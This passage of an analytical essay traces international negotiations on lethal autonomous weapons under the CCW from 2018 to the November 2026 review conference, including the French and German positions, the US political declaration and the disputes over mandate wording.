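In its 2018 report, the GGE sorted the proposals before it into four categories. The first was a legally binding instrument. The second was a political declaration on principles such as human control and accountability, with "elements of transparency and technology review". The third was more work on how existing law applies, including best practices for weapons reviews, and the fourth was the view that no further legal measures were needed. The group discussed the pros and cons of each but chose none.

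The group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Several overlap with what France and Germany wanted. Under these, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Armed forces must operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". States must determine, in accordance with their existing obligations, whether using a new weapon would be lawful. Other principles cover hacking, the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons, the need to protect civilian technology, and the need for diplomats to avoid anthropomorphising the machines.

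None of the principles requires a person to control the use of force itself. The officer who launched the patrolling munition would satisfy the principles by being in a chain of command and being accountable for whatever it hit, even with no say in which vehicle it struck.

The omission probably explains why Russia and the United States accepted the principles after rejecting a declaration. Most of the ten principles restate duties that states already had, and the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The group, which works by consensus, could therefore agree on a non-binding text within a year of the Franco-German proposal, but only by leaving out the proposal's central commitment.

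### The declaration of September 2019

The GGE added an eleventh principle in 2019. It holds that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, and that its extent should depend on factors such as the operational context. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Richard Moyes, describes this as useful but only a placeholder. "Operational context" could mean one particular attack or something as broad as use at sea. CCW states adopted all eleven principles that November.

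Two months earlier, on 26 September, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and dozens of other countries had endorsed the eleven principles in a declaration at the UN in New York. They did so through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an initiative that France and Germany led to promote a "rules-based international order". The declaration has a few introductory paragraphs, with the principles attached. The ministers called on states to help the GGE develop a "normative and operational framework" for lethal autonomous weapons, and to apply the principles worldwide and expand them.

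This text contains much less than the 2017 working paper. The declaration proposed in that paper would have affirmed human control over lethal force, whereas the ministers in 2019 wanted future weapons to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". State control differs from human control, since a government can fully control its arsenal and still own weapons that pick their own targets. The attached principles mention weapons reviews only as an existing duty, without the greater openness that France and Germany had asked for. The code of conduct and the group of technical experts are missing.

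The two governments arguably still achieved what they had promised. They had wanted a political declaration on autonomous weapons as a first step, and dozens of foreign ministers endorsed one that called for further steps. Article 36 considered this a relabelling of the principles. Moyes wrote that calling them a political declaration "enables those states to argue that they have fulfilled previous assertions" while their content stays the same.

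Article 36 was right about the content. The United States, Russia and China were not members of the Alliance and had already accepted the same principles in Geneva, so the declaration did not extend those principles to any military power. It did add political weight, because no group of that seniority had acknowledged the threat before, according to Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution*.

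Human Rights Watch found the declaration "unambitious" because it fell far short of a treaty, and "ambiguous" because governments disagreed on whether a normative framework meant a treaty or guidelines that would leave the law unchanged. Even so, Wareham called the declaration "yet another step down the path" to an inevitable treaty and urged France and Germany to open negotiations on one.

The episode is a poor test of whether a declaration leads to a treaty or replaces one. Russia and the United States had called treaty negotiations "premature" in August 2019, a month before the ministers met, so the declaration did not cause their refusal. The declaration was probably too weak to help or hinder the talks much.

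It also seems unlikely that it could have changed what armies do. The group Article 36 thought the principle on weapons reviews "does not add anything of value" because it repeats a treaty duty. The group saw more promise in the principle that risk assessments should be part of the design and testing of any weapon. That commitment does not depend on Additional Protocol I, so it arguably covers states that never joined the Protocol.

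### The two-tier approach of 2021 and 2022

France and Germany used the phrase "normative and operational framework" again in their joint outline of 2021. The outline restored parts of the original proposal that the 2019 declaration had left out, including the technical committee.

In July 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden sent all CCW states a joint working paper proposing what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions so that people keep appropriate control and remain accountable. This division is much like the French one between fully and partially autonomous weapons.

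This was a considerable change for France, at least in language. In April 2018 it had rejected any move to negotiate new international law, and four years later it was asking states to outlaw some weapons. But the first tier covered roughly the weapons that France had already renounced, and the patrolling munition would fall in the second. The approach's effect on real weapons therefore depended on how strict the second tier was and whether states made it binding.

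### The American declaration of 2023

The United States opposed a declaration on autonomous weapons in 2017, but in February 2023 it launched its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators to understand a system's limits, test systems for their intended purposes, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

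France and Germany had wanted practices like these in a code of conduct. But the American text does not require a minimum level of human control over an attack, which is consistent with the American position in Geneva.

By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the US declaration, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not Russia or China. France had hoped a non-binding text would bring in rival military powers, but this one had the support of the United States, which wrote it, and not of its main rivals.

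The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated a month before the declaration's launch, already required senior review, realistic testing and training. The declaration therefore added little to what the American armed forces were already supposed to do. It may have mattered more to smaller countries without such rules. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement it, but they decide what is appropriate and nobody inspects the results, so outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a state had changed its procedures.

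### The draft text and the 42 states

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). This wording allowed the elements to end up in either a treaty or a non-binding text.

The group worked through a draft that diplomats called the rolling text and revised after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a sentence provisionally and withdraw its agreement at the end.

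France and Germany were among the 42 states that declared this draft ready for negotiation in September 2025. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had taken that view, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself. Germany had presented the 2017 declaration as a first step, and it now wanted a second. But the 2025 statement did not commit either government to a treaty, because the draft was still a set of elements for an instrument of unspecified legal force.

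The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the elements characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention. They exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and timing.

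That definition is much broader than the one France offered in 2017, and it would cover both the patrolling munition and the anti-tank shell that a delegation presented in 2018. States should use such weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine too much.

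The elements are closer in substance to what France and Germany proposed in 2017 than their own 2019 declaration was. The limits on targets, time and area also appear in their 2021 outline. However, the elements set conditions for using weapons that choose their own targets, which implies that armies will use them. If the human "final decision" that France spoke of in 2017 means a decision about each target, the elements do not require it. The shell would probably be allowed too, because the elements require that a weapon can be stopped only where feasible.

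The ICRC objected that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition. It noted that a ban on weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict had broad support but was left out of the final text. Human Rights Watch was more positive in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It thought the group's report did not fully reflect the progress that states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

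### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what the GGE would do next. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) cites a Guardian report that some 50 states, including France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a specific mandate aimed at a new protocol on 13 November, but France and Germany did not co-author it.

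The United States had submitted its own plan on 4 November. It argued that a non-binding document was best because states could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The following comparison comes from 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
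| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American arguments about speed and flexibility are close to those that supporters of the Franco-German declaration had used. In 2017 the supporters were arguing for some action when the United States wanted none. By 2026 most states wanted a treaty, and the United States used similar arguments to resist it. The American plan put off even the report until 2031, so it could also have made a non-binding text the last step, as Frank Sauer had feared.

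Russia was more obstructive. It objected to the agenda on the first day, NPR reported, and Politico reported that it blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes both accounts. Delegates continued talks informally to get around the Russian veto. Nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations, according to the Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

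Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). According to Løvold, the treaty's supporters first gave up a "protocol" for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

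Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. The GGE is to move from collecting elements to drafting an instrument, by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement that law. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. That question divided states in 2017 and is still open.

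Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

France and Germany again took positions in the middle. Citing Politico, Stanciuc reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The French idea resembles one of the compromises in Løvold's account, and the German wording is close to the final text. Both positions went further than a political declaration, but Germany's is surprising because its government had described the declaration as a first step towards a ban. Germany may have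 been looking for wording that Russia and the United States could accept, as it had done with its rival mandate in 2018.

Russia would not accept even a text that left its legal force open, as long as it contained the word "negotiate". This strongly supports the doubt that the CCW could produce a treaty by consensus, and several campaigners have now given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere". Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of its parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, but that conference would probably work by consensus too.

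The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that urged CCW members to proceed to negotiations. States could use such a majority to start treaty talks outside the CCW, where no single government could stop them. France's old objection would still apply, because the states it most wanted to bind would be among the least likely to join. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution, and China abstained.
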